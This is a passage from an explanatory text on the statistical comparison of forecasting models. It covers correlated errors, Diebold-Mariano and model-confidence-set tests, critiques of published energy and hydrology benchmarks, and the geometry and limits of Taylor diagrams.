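The second and third rows both have large *p*-values, but AODE and hidden naive Bayes are almost certainly equivalent, while naive Bayes and J48 are almost certainly not. It is unclear from the data whether naive Bayes or J48 is better. The two programs in the last row are equivalent for practical purposes, even though the *p*-value is tiny.

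A researcher who needs a decision can assign a loss to each mistake. If a wrong conclusion has a loss of 20 and drawing no conclusion has a loss of 1, the researcher minimizes expected loss by deciding only when one probability exceeds 0.95. *Time for a change* also applied this rule to single data sets, using a Bayesian form of the corrected *t*-test for cross-validation scores. In 540 comparisons (ten pairs of classifiers on 54 data sets), the ordinary corrected test found 199 significant differences. The Bayesian analysis also found a difference in 142 of these, but classified 6 as equivalent and left 51 undecided. Of the 341 non-significant comparisons, it classified 74 as equivalent.

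The prior had little effect here. Moving the imaginary difference from zero to plus or minus infinity changed the probability that AODE and hidden naive Bayes are equivalent from 0.956 to 0.961 or 0.950. With six sites, the prior would matter more because it would carry one-thirteenth of the total weight instead of about one-hundredth.

The choice of region matters much more. In the six-site example, A's error is 0.1 lower than B's at five sites and 0.1 higher at the sixth. With a region of ±0.08, the test gives a probability of about 0.73 that A is better and 0.27 that the models are equivalent. With a region of ±0.12, every average falls inside and the probability of equivalence is 1. The data and the Wilcoxon *p*-value of 0.22 are the same in both cases. A researcher who chooses the region after seeing the differences can therefore reach either conclusion. Researchers need to choose it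 before the comparison and for a practical reason, such as the smallest error that would change a flood warning.

*Time for a change* calls one percentage point reasonable for classification and says that other fields may need another value. Even in classification, using the same region for all data sets assumes that a point of accuracy matters equally on each of them. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors, yet this gain lies on the edge of the region and counts as no difference. The Bayesian test thus assumes that gaps are comparable across data sets, which Demšar doubted. It relies on this assumption more heavily than the Wilcoxon test does, because the region has to be in the units of the scores.

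## Forecasts over time and across sites

Rank tests assume that the rows of a score table are independent, which is reasonable when each row is a separate data set but seldom holds for forecasts of river levels, electricity demand or inflation. A model that forecasts too low at noon usually forecasts too low at one o'clock, and if a storm causes large errors at one gauge, it often does so at the next gauge downstream. A rank test applied to thousands of hourly errors, or to hundreds of neighbouring sites, therefore overstates the evidence for a difference between models.

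### Errors that persist

A comparison depends on the difference between two models' losses, where the loss is the penalty for an error, such as its square. If both models miss a cold snap by the same amount, the difference is zero and the shared miss does no harm. The trouble comes when one model's advantage lasts for a while. Suppose the correlation between one day's difference and the next is ρ, and it falls to ρ², ρ³ and so on at longer gaps. Then *n* days tell us about as much about the average difference as

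n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days would. A year of daily scores is worth about 122 days if ρ is 0.5, and 19 if it is 0.9. A test that ignores the correlation, with a cut-off of 0.05, finds a difference between two equally good models in about 26 per cent of studies in the first case and 65 per cent in the second.

Forecasting several steps ahead makes a model's errors correlated even when the model has no persistent faults. Suppose a model issues a forecast every day for the day one week ahead. The errors of Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share six of their seven days of unforeseeable events, from Tuesday to the following Monday. Forecasts issued seven days apart share none. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, states the general rule that, for ideal forecasts *k* steps ahead, errors at least *k* steps apart are independent.

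If a model issues a new week-long forecast every hour, the forecast windows overlap, and each hour falls inside as many as 168 of them. A test that uses these windows as blocks counts the same unexpected value up to 168 times.

### The effective number of sites

Sites share weather, geology and economic conditions, so their score differences are correlated, much as fold scores are. With *n* sites and an average correlation of ρ between pairs of sites, the effective number of sites is

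n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the same correction that reduced the questions in *DiagnosticIQ* to about 130. With 30 sites and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 30/6.8, or about 4.4. A paired *t*-test that treated the 30 sites as independent would declare a difference between two equal models in about 49 per cent of studies, if the differences were normal and equally correlated.

| Sites | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
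|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of sites cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding sites in the same region soon stops helping. Sites in another river basin or climate help much more because they lower the average correlation ρ.

The formula uses the correlation of the score differences between models, which can be far lower than the correlation of the measurements. Levels in two neighbouring wells may rise and fall together even though a different model forecasts better at each. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation from the score differences, which few papers do.

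Mbouopda, Guyet and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental study of time series forecasting methods for groundwater level prediction*, compared forecasting methods at 1,026 French monitoring wells using the Friedman test and pairwise tests, and reported the results in critical difference diagrams. Both tests treat the wells as independent, but Mbouopda and colleagues expect strong co-linearity between nearby wells in the same aquifer, and similar signals wherever the rainfall is similar. If the differences between methods had an average correlation of 0.05 between wells, the 1,026 wells would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. For ten methods, the Nemenyi critical difference would then be 3.0 instead of 0.42.

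All the scores also come from a single 93-day period, although Mbouopda and colleagues note that some times of year are easier to predict than others. Even with more wells, the study would have covered only one season. Its ranking of methods may well hold elsewhere in France over the same three months, but there is little evidence on whether it would hold the following summer.

### Two forecasts of one series

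The standard test for two forecasts of the same series comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It works on the loss differential, the first forecast's loss minus the second's at each time *t*:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of *d* is zero. The researcher can choose any loss function, and the test needs only the errors, so it also works for forecasts from a survey or a competitor's secret model. The statistic divides the average differential by its standard error:

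DM = d̄ / √(V / n)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of *d*, and γⱼ is its autocovariance at lag *j*, which measures how much values *j* steps apart move together. *V* is the long-run variance. Without the autocovariances, the formula would give an ordinary *t*-test on the differences. The sum stops at lag *h* − 1, where *h* is the forecast horizon, because overlap between forecasts explains correlation only up to that lag. In large samples, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

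At site 1 of the six-site table, model A has an RMSE of 1.0 and model B 1.1. Suppose these figures summarise 100 daily forecasts made three days ahead, with γ₀ = 0.64, γ₁ = 0.40 and γ₂ = 0.20. The mean squared errors are 1.00 and 1.21, so B's loss minus A's averages 0.21. Treating the days as independent gives 0.21/√(0.64/100) = 2.63 and *p* = 0.009. The long-run variance is 0.64 + 2 × (0.40 + 0.20) = 1.84, which gives DM = 1.55 and *p* = 0.12.

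In short samples, the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the Equality of Prediction Mean Squared Errors*, multiply the statistic by a factor that allows for bias in the variance estimate:

√( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n )

The corrected test also uses a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal. In the example, the correction factor is 0.975, the statistic falls to 1.51 and *p* rises to 0.13. With 40 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the factor is 0.71, and the correction can easily change whether the result is significant.

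Two recent papers on forecasting inflation and unemployment with machine learning routinely apply this correction. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses 204 to 208 forecasts per comparison, which it describes as modest for a test that relies on large samples. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) tests four machine-learning models against whichever of two traditional models has the lower RMSE at each horizon. Picking the better benchmark after seeing the scores makes it slightly harder for the new models to win.

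### Choosing the variance estimate

The simple formula for *V* can give a negative result when some of the estimated autocovariances are negative. A common alternative, the Bartlett estimate, gives less weight to longer lags, which ensures that the result is never negative. In the example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two lags reduce *V* to 1.31 and raise DM to 1.84, with *p* = 0.07. A researcher working at the 0.10 level would now reject the null hypothesis from the same data.

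Including more lags in the variance estimate usually makes the variance larger and the test statistic smaller. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes an estimator that uses lags up to the fourth root of *n*, or 10 lags for 10,000 forecasts, and it tends to have this effect particularly in long samples. Because results can depend on the estimator, *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) repeats its tests with several, which is sensible when the first result is close to the cut-off.

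Another approach allows for noise in the variance estimate by using a wider reference distribution. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) describe a version that estimates *V* from the *m* slowest cycles in the differential and compares the statistic with a *t* distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. With *m* = 5, the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 2.23 instead of 1.96.

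### When the differential drifts

All of these estimators assume that the correlation dies out quickly compared with the length of the sample. Coroneo and Iacone studied the case where it dies out slowly, which is common in comparisons with a naive benchmark because such a benchmark can be wrong in the same direction for years.

Their example is inflation in the euro area. They compared a simple autoregressive forecast, which predicts from the latest value, with a constant forecast of 2 per cent, the central bank's target, and with a rolling average. When inflation moves away from 2 per cent, the constant forecast makes large errors month after month, so the loss differential drifts slowly. The test failed to reject equal accuracy even at short horizons, where the benchmarks were less accurate.

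As the dependence grows, the test first loses power. Past a certain point, the distribution of the statistic no longer depends on whether the forecasts are equally accurate, and the test often rejects a true null hypothesis. This happens because dependence reduces the effective sample size. Sixty monthly differences with a month-to-month correlation of 0.95 carry only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and no variance estimate can make up for that. The same correlation would matter much less in a sample of 5,000 differences.

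A good forecast may therefore be significantly better than a nearly equal rival but not significantly better than a poor one, because the poor one's errors are more persistent. Coroneo and Iacone suggest checking the differential for a unit root, meaning a drift with no tendency to return to an average, before trusting the test. A plot of the differential over time would also reveal most of the serious cases.

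The average can also hide a change in which model is better. If model A wins for two years and B wins by as much for the next two, the expected average differential is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test has no difference to detect. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes the fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi, which can detect such changes. The test computes a similar statistic over a moving window and compares the most extreme value with simulated cut-offs. It has more power than the Diebold-Mariano test when one model is better in only part of the period, and less when the difference is constant.

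### One score for all the stations

Weather forecasts combine both problems, since each day produces errors at many stations and several lead times. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, corrects forecasts of solar radiation at 18 stations in Chile and of visibility at 30 stations in central Europe. One of the paper's measures, the energy score, gets around the dependence between stations by giving each forecast case a single score. It treats the observations at all the stations as one point with 18 or 30 coordinates and measures how well the forecast matches that point.

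A Diebold-Mariano test on these scores needs no assumption about how stations depend on each other, because the stations no longer appear as separate rows. The long-run variance accounts for the remaining dependence over time. However, the conclusion applies only to this network of stations, not to new ones. Lakatos tests each lead time separately and adjusts the results with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

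Lakatos chose the balance between two parts of the network's training objective partly by counting how often each version significantly outperformed the reference methods. If the same forecast cases were used for this choice and for the final comparison, the final tests favour the chosen version and their *p*-values are weaker evidence.

### Many models: the model confidence set

With ten models there are 45 Diebold-Mariano tests, and often no natural baseline. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, ask instead which models the data can rule out as the best. The best models are those with the lowest expected loss, and there may be several. The procedure removes models one at a time:

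1. Start with all the models. At each time, subtract the average loss of the models in the set from each model's own loss.
2. Average these differences over time and divide each average by its standard error. A large positive value marks a model that is worse than its rivals.
3. Test whether all the models in the set are equally good, using the largest of these values as the statistic. A bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive times shows how large it would be by chance.
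4. If the test rejects, remove the model with the largest value and return to step 1. If it does not, stop. The models that remain are the model confidence set.

All the models share the same resampled times, as in White's Reality Check. At a cut-off of 0.05, the final set contains all the best models with a probability of at least 95 per cent in large samples.

The procedure runs several tests at 0.05 but needs no Bonferroni correction, because the only error that counts is removing one of the best models. While the set still contains inferior models, one of them will have the largest value if there are enough data, so it is removed first. The best models are at risk only when no others are left. The hypothesis of equality is then true, and the test rejects it 5 per cent of the time.

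Each model also gets a *p*-value, which is the largest *p*-value of any test up to and including the one that removed it. Suppose there are five models and successive tests give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.24. At a cut-off of 0.05, the procedure removes three models and keeps two. The third model removed has a *p*-value of 0.03, because at any cut-off below 0.03 the procedure would have stopped before reaching it.

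Inclusion in the set is weak evidence for a model. With a short or noisy sample, the set may include every model, and an erratic model can survive because the data are too noisy to exclude it. A set that keeps two of twenty models is informative, but one that keeps eighteen mostly indicates that the study was too small. Like the Diebold-Mariano test, the method also needs a loss differential that does not drift.

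### Many series: multiple comparisons with the best

Forecasting competitions have thousands of series but only a few forecasts of each. The M3 competition, published in 2000, scored 24 methods on 3,003 business and economic series, and its organisers drew their conclusions from averages without statistical tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, tested the results by ranking the methods within each series and using multiple comparisons with the best.

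The method draws an interval around each mean rank:

mean rankⱼ ± CD/2

where CD is the Nemenyi critical difference. Any method whose interval lies entirely above that of the best-ranked method is significantly worse than it. Two intervals of this width fail to overlap exactly when the mean ranks are more than one CD apart, which is why *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* calls the procedure practically equivalent to Nemenyi's. In the six-site example, the intervals are 0.49 to 1.84 for A, 1.16 to 2.51 for B and 2.32 to 3.68 for C. C is therefore significantly worse than the best model, A, and B is not.

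Koning and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy among the methods. They also confirmed one of the competition's best-known conclusions, that complex methods did not do significantly better than simple ones. That result is fairly informative because the test could detect small differences, since with 24 methods and 3,003 series the critical difference is only 0.66 of a rank.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that researchers can rank the methods at each step of the horizon, for each series or for each data set. Ranking at every step of an 18-month forecast turns each series into 18 rows and divides the critical difference by 4.2, although the 18 errors come from one forecast of one series. Ranking once per series avoids this, but the series may still depend on each other, for example when a recession affects hundreds of them.

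### Two benchmarks that count households

Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026) had to deal with both kinds of overlap in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*. They trained nine neural networks on hourly electricity use in 560 London households, using five lengths of input history and forecasting one, four and seven days ahead. They first ranked the models within each forecast window. The Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis in every configuration (*p* < 0.001). They recognised that this was nearly inevitable with so many overlapping windows.

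The Vargha-Delaney statistic measures the size of the difference between two models as the probability that one model's error on a random window is higher than the other's. All 540 comparisons in the study, from 36 pairs of models in 15 configurations, gave values between 0.467 and 0.533. The conventional threshold for a small effect is 0.56, so the models looked nearly equivalent.

The significance check used a bootstrap that resampled whole households, 2,000 times per configuration. Each household's windows stay together in a bootstrap sample, so the correlation between them does not make the results look more precise than they are. Of the 540 differences, 453 were still significant. The least robust difference, between the networks TSMixer and SCINet, was not significant in 7 of the 15 configurations.

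The two results are compatible, because a very small advantage can be real, and 560 households are enough to detect it if it appears in most of them. Whether the advantage is large enough to matter is a separate decision, which analysts can make in advance by setting a region of practical equivalence.

The Vargha-Delaney values, however, probably make the models look more alike than they are. In its usual form, the statistic compares errors from two windows drawn separately, so it mixes the difference between models with the much larger difference between easy and hard windows. It is the same proportion as *U*/(*nm*) in the Mann-Whitney test. In the six-site example, it is only 0.58 for C against A, although C is worse at every site. With a week of input and a one-day forecast, the mean absolute errors in the London study run from 0.192 to 0.207 kilowatt-hours, so the worst model's error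 is 8 per cent higher than the best's, which might matter to a utility.

The second data set, with 73 American households and readings every 15 minutes, showed larger effects. They grew with the forecast horizon, reaching 0.63 for some pairs of models at one week. Kavoosighafi and colleagues ran the household bootstrap only on the London data, so the evidence for the American differences, which matter more in practice, comes from tests that count windows rather than households.

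For seven poorer households, one model had a mean squared error of 0.134 and the worst had 0.192. The paper calls this ranking unstable because the gap was smaller than one standard error of a model's mean, which ranged from 0.069 to 0.110. But that standard error mostly reflects how much the households differ from each other. Since every model forecast the same seven households, the right comparison uses the differences between models within each household. Seven households are still very few, and the published figures don't show whether the first model's lead was consistent across them.

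Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, reduces the data further before any test. The study compares 24 forecasting configurations on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. For each home, each configuration forecasts the 30 days after each of 48 weekly starting dates, which makes 54,720 forecasts per configuration. The 30-day windows overlap, so each day of the test year is forecast about four times. Neupane averages a configuration's forecasts for each home into one score and ranks the 24 configurations within each home, so the test has 38 blocks, one per home.

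At a horizon of one week, the Friedman test still finds clear differences between the configurations. Its statistic is 655.5 out of a possible 874, so the configurations rank in much the same order from house to house. With so many configurations, the critical difference is large, at 5.90 ranks, so Neupane also compares the best-ranked configuration with each of the others, using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

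| One-week forecasts | Mean rank | Compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of seven models | 3.55 | (leader) |
| Chronos-2 | 3.74 | Tied, adjusted *p* = 0.51 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.87 | Tied, adjusted *p* = 0.51 |
| Ensemble with weather data | 4.95 | Significantly worse |
| Chronos-Bolt | 5.13 | Tied, adjusted *p* = 0.51 |

Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt are large models pretrained on other time series. In the last two rows, the ensemble with weather data has a better mean rank than Chronos-Bolt, yet it loses to the leader, the plain ensemble, and Chronos-Bolt does not. This is because the two ensembles are similar, and the weather version scored better than the plain one in only 26 per cent of the houses, so its deficit is small but consistent. Chronos-Bolt sometimes beats the leader and sometimes trails it. Neupane reports ties without naming a single winner.

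Neupane chose the leading configuration after seeing the ranks and corrected for only 23 comparisons, although the choice drew on all 276 pairs. The houses also share one city, one year and one weather record, and every model missed the start of the heating season in December 2024. If the differences between configurations had a correlation of 0.1 across houses, the 38 houses would provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

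The starting dates are weekly and all fall on Sundays, so the one-day forecasts are all for Mondays. Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives one day ahead, but this was tested only on 48 Mondays.

### P-values of zero

*Deep Learning Models for Water Stage Predictions in South Florida* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2023) is an example of what can happen without such care. The study trained five neural networks to predict the water level up to 24 hours ahead at four stations on the last few miles of the Miami River. The preferred design, RCNN, feeds the output of a recurrent network into a convolutional one. The study used Wilcoxon tests to compare RCNN with the other four networks and with HEC-RAS, a standard physical simulation of rivers. The *p*-values for RCNN against the other networks range from 2 × 10⁻⁸ down to 0.

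A Wilcoxon *p*-value is never exactly zero, so a printed zero was either rounded or too small for the software to represent. With four stations as blocks, the smallest possible value would be 0.125. The paper does not state the sample size, but only a very large number of rows could produce such small values. The test years, 2019 and 2020, have 17,544 hours at each station, or 70,176 station-hours across the four.

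With that many rows, almost any difference is significant. Suppose one model has the smaller error in 52 per cent of the hours at one station. The table shows the *p*-value from a sign test, depending on how strongly winning in one hour is correlated with winning in the next:

| Correlation from hour to hour | Effective number of hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,544 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 5,848 | 0.002 |
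| 0.9 | 923 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 0.71 |

Treating the four stations as independent would reduce the first p-value to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, and a model that won in 57.3 per cent of the station-hours would have a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. But the stations share the same tides and storms. Hourly water-level errors are also likely to persist from one hour to the next, because a river takes hours to respond to rain or an open gate and the 24-hour forecasts overlap.

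The *p*-values don't follow the size of the improvement either. At station S1, RCNN has a mean absolute error of 0.072 feet and HEC-RAS has 0.176, and *p* is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At S26 the errors are almost the same, 0.182 and 0.184, yet the paper gives *p* as 0. This may be because the tests compared the signed errors shown in the paper's plots. Such a test would detect whether one model's forecasts run consistently higher than the other's, not which model is more accurate.

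The results for one-hour forecasts support the same conclusion. The plain recurrent network has a lower mean absolute error than RCNN, 0.075 feet against 0.097, and the *p*-value for this pair is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Shi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the *p*-values as confirming that RCNN is superior, although they write in their introduction that the differences between the networks were not statistically significant.

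RCNN has the lowest average error over the whole 24 hours and at three of the four stations. The networks run hundreds of times faster than HEC-RAS, a difference that needs no significance test. A Diebold-Mariano test at each station, with a long-run variance that covers at least 23 hourly lags, would show whether the gains in accuracy are likely to continue there. The data cover only one river, so the sample size for a claim about other rivers is one.

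## What Taylor diagrams and violin plots show and hide

A *p*-value doesn't show what kind of error a model makes, such as whether its forecasts come too late or vary too little, so researchers often print a Taylor diagram or a violin plot beside their tests. Both leave out information that matters when comparing models, including which scores come from the same site.

### The geometry of a Taylor diagram

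*Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram* (Taylor, 2001) compares 28 climate models' simulations of the yearly cycle of rainfall over India. A plot with 28 curves was too crowded to read, so Taylor reduced each model to one point.

The method begins by subtracting from the forecasts *f* and the observations *r* their own means, which removes any constant bias. The RMSE of what remains is the centred RMSE, written E′:

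E′² = average of [(f − mean of f) − (r − mean of r)]²

Multiplying out the square gives the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the observations, minus twice their covariance. The covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation *R*, so

E′² = σf² + σr² − 2 σf σr R

This has the same form as the law of cosines. If two sides of a triangle have lengths *a* and *b* and meet at an angle φ, the third side *c* satisfies

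c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos φ

The two standard deviations can therefore be drawn as two sides of a triangle. If the angle between them has cosine *R*, the third side is the centred RMSE.

A Taylor diagram shows the observations as a reference point on the horizontal axis, at a distance σr from the origin. Each model is plotted at a distance σf from the origin, at the angle from that axis whose cosine is its correlation with the observations. The distance between a model and the reference point is the model's centred RMSE, so good models lie close to the reference point. A model whose forecasts vary too much lies farther from the origin than the reference point does, and a model with poor timing lies at a large angle from the horizontal axis.

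In the rainfall example, models A, B and C had similar correlations with the observations, but B's seasonal swing was much too small and C's far too large. Model D had about the right swing, but its monsoon came too early, so its correlation was low.

Here are two invented models, X and Y, for observations with a standard deviation of 1:

| Model | Correlation | Standard deviation | Angle | Distance from reference |
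|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 |
| Y | 0.95 | 1.3 | 18° | 0.47 |

X's squared distance is 0.81 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.90, or 0.19, and Y's is 1.69 + 1 − 2 × 1.3 × 0.95, or 0.22. Y follows the ups and downs of the observations better than X but exaggerates them, so it is farther from the reference. If a researcher shrank Y's departures from its mean by a factor of 0.73, its squared distance would fall to 0.10, about half of X's.

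Dividing each variable's standard deviations by the observed one puts the reference at 1 for every variable, so one diagram can show temperature, rainfall and wind together. Models may still compare differently on each variable. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026) uses Taylor diagrams to compare two climate models that rely on deep learning, NeuralGCM and ACE2, with conventional models from the international CMIP6 project. For air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, from March to May, NeuralGCM was comparable to the best CMIP6 models and ACE2 was near the weaker edge of the group. For rainfall in the same months, ACE2 did unusually well, while the version of NeuralGCM tested fell outside the better part of the group.

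### Why the closest model often varies too little

All models with the same correlation lie on one straight line from the origin. The point on that line closest to the reference is the foot of the perpendicular, *R* × σr from the origin. At a correlation of 0.90, a model is therefore closest to the reference when its standard deviation is 0.90 times the observed one, as it is for model X. A model with the same correlation and the correct standard deviation of 1 would be slightly further from the reference, at 0.45.

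The effect is larger when the correlation is low. With a correlation of 0.5, a model with the correct standard deviation lies at a distance of 1.0, the same as a model that forecasts the average every day. Halving its standard deviation would reduce the distance to 0.87.

In *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, Chen, King and Yu (2026) report results that fit this pattern. They compared four models that estimate how much of the sky convective cloud, which forms in rising warm air, covers. The reference was a detailed physical simulation, with a standard deviation of 7.645 at the one site they examined. Two of the models are Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which give some insight into why an input leads to a particular output. One EBM was trained on the whole map and the other on regional data.

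| Model | Correlation | Standard deviation | Standard deviation that would minimise distance | Centred RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.747 | 5.72 | 5.71 | 5.09 |
| Regional EBM | 0.525 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 6.51 |
| Whole-map EBM | 0.471 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 6.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.466 | 1.71 | 3.56 | 7.00 |

The neural network has the smallest centred RMSE. Its standard deviation is 25 per cent below that of the reference, which is almost exactly the value that minimises centred RMSE at its correlation. This is typical of models trained to minimise squared error, because moving uncertain estimates towards the average lowers their expected squared error. If the network's estimates varied as much as the reference at the same correlation, its centred RMSE would rise by 7 per cent, to 5.44.

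The most accurate forecast in this sense may be a poor choice for someone who needs realistic extremes. A flood forecaster who picks the model closest to the reference may get one that rarely predicts a flood. Readers can see this problem on the diagram only if they check each model's distance from the origin as well as its distance from the reference.

### Taylor's skill scores

Researchers often want one number for each point. Taylor suggested

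S = 4(1 + R) / [ (s + 1/s)² × (1 + R₀) ]

where *s* is the model's standard deviation divided by the observed one, and *R*₀ is the highest correlation that any model could achieve. The term (*s* + 1/*s*)² has its lowest value, 4, when *s* is 1, and it treats a model with twice the observed variation the same as one with half. The score is 1 when the variation is right and the correlation equals *R*₀. Unlike the distance, it does not reward a model for varying too little.

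A second version puts more weight on correlation by raising 1 + *R* and 1 + *R*₀ to the fourth power. The choice between the two changes which of the invented models is better, as these scores with *R*₀ = 1 show:

| Model | Distance | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Y | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The same happened with two of the rainfall models. Taylor offered the scores only as examples and argued that no single score suits every purpose, because the relative importance of timing and variation depends on the application.

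Researchers also have to choose a value for *R*₀. Taylor estimated it for the Indian rainfall by running one climate model six times from different starting conditions and averaging the correlations between the runs, which gave 0.9976. *Impact of climate change on site characteristics of eight major astronomical observatories* (2022) set it to 0.995, which it calls arbitrary. Within one variable, changing *R*₀ multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. It can change whether a model passes a fixed threshold, and the 2022 paper uses the score to sort models into quality classes. Taylor asks researchers to report *R*₀ with every score.

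### Errors that do not move the point

Because the diagram uses centred data, a constant bias has no effect on it. The full RMSE follows from

RMSE² = bias² + E′²

Adding 0.5 to every forecast from model X leaves its point on the Taylor diagram 0.44 from the reference but raises its RMSE to √(0.19 + 0.25), or 0.66. Model Y, which is unbiased and has an RMSE of 0.47, is then clearly more accurate, although X is still closer to the reference on the diagram.

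There are several ways to show the bias. Taylor suggested drawing a line from the model's point, at right angles to the line joining it to the reference, with a length equal to the bias. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the far end of this line to the reference is the full RMSE. Researchers can also add percentage bias to the usual plot (Climate Data Guide, *Taylor Diagrams*). The target diagram, a later design, gives bias its own axis. Reporting bias in a table also works. *Wavelet-SARIMA-Transformer* (Saikia, Goswami and Kakaty, 2025), a study of monthly rainfall in north-east India, does this with percentage bias.

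Pooling data from many sites causes a different problem, because it can hide a model's failure to predict change over time. Suppose that average flow varies between rivers with a standard deviation of 3, and that each river's daily flow varies about its own average with a standard deviation of 1. A model that forecasts each river's average every day cannot predict any change over time. Over all rivers, however, its correlation with the observations is 0.95, and its normalised distance from the reference is 0.32, closer than either X or Y. Drawing a point for each site, or subtracting each site's average first, would show this failure.

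Software defaults can also hide information. The Taylor diagram function in the R package plotrix shows only positive correlations by default, according to its manual page, R Documentation's *Taylor diagram*. A model whose predictions tend to move in the opposite direction to the observations therefore falls outside the default plot.

Crowding limits how many models one diagram can show. Anžel, Yang and Hattab (2026), in *A Multi-Technique Approach for Improving Summary Polar Diagrams*, put the limit at 20 models and a reference, because readers cannot tell more than that many colours apart. They built an interactive version that groups nearby points into clusters, lets the user zoom in, and shows each statistic on a separate straight axis.

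Many readers may find these diagrams unfamiliar. Of the 21 participants in the study's trial, 95 per cent had never used a diagram of this kind, though most had a master's degree or a doctorate. Anžel and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between people with high and low scores for reading graphs, which they take as support for the design. This is weak evidence, because the reported effect sizes imply that only five people were in the high-scoring group. The trial also used an interactive diagram related to the Taylor diagram, with a tutorial before each task, so it does not show how well people read a printed Taylor diagram.

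### The missing uncertainty

Each point on a Taylor diagram is an estimate from a limited sample, but the usual plot gives no sign of its precision. For a correlation, Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval if the data are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[ (1 + R) / (1 − R) ]

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3). For model X, with a correlation of 0.90 and 100 independent observations, *z* is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.10. The 95 per cent interval for *z* runs from 1.27 to 1.67, which converts back to correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. On the diagram, that is an arc from 31° to 21°. The standard deviation is uncertain too, so the model's true position could be anywhere in a small patch around its plotted point.

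Smaller samples make the patch larger. *Evaluating the mechanical behavior of plastic waste modified asphalt* (Alqubaysi, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) includes Taylor diagrams and uses 63 of its 210 samples (30 per cent) as the test set. With 63 independent cases, the interval for a correlation of 0.90 is 0.84 to 0.94. The samples come from 23 published articles, and samples from the same laboratory probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is likely to be greater.

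Persistence over time has the same effect. If both the forecasts and the observations have a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, 100 days provide about as much information about *R* as 22 independent days, and the interval widens to 0.77–0.96.

The difference between X and Y is small compared with this uncertainty. With 100 independent days and normal errors, their distances of 0.44 and 0.47 would differ significantly at the 0.05 level only if the correlation between the two models' errors were above about 0.93. Readers of the diagram would probably still call X the better model.

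Bootstrapped points show the uncertainty directly:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of times, in blocks if the errors persist.
2. Use the same times for the observations and for every model, and recalculate the correlations and standard deviations.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the resampled observations, so that the reference stays at 1, and plot the new points.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. Each model becomes a cloud of points.

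Two models' clouds of resampled points can overlap even when one model is closer to the reference in nearly every resample, because the same easy or hard days shift both models' points together. To compare the models, researchers should therefore calculate the difference between their distances from the reference in each resample and report an interval for it.

Taylor warned that a bootstrap has to respect the correlation of the data over time and space. *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, explains that spatial correlation is usually harder to handle, because many weather variables are highly correlated across areas that are large relative to the study region. It suggests simulating data from an assumed statistical model instead of bootstrapping, but the right model may differ for each variable and region. Training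 slides from UCAR (2009), the American consortium for atmospheric research, add the usual warning about multiple comparisons.

*Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) is a good current example of the resampling. It compares forecasts of rain and snow from atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of very moist air. Because the 24-hour evaluation periods overlap, the researchers resampled whole events 5,000 times to calculate 95 per cent intervals for the bias, the correlation and two other scores. The intervals were generally narrow compared with the differences between the forecasting systems, though some were wider at long lead times. The study shows these results in separate charts, but resampling by event would work equally well for points on a Taylor diagram.

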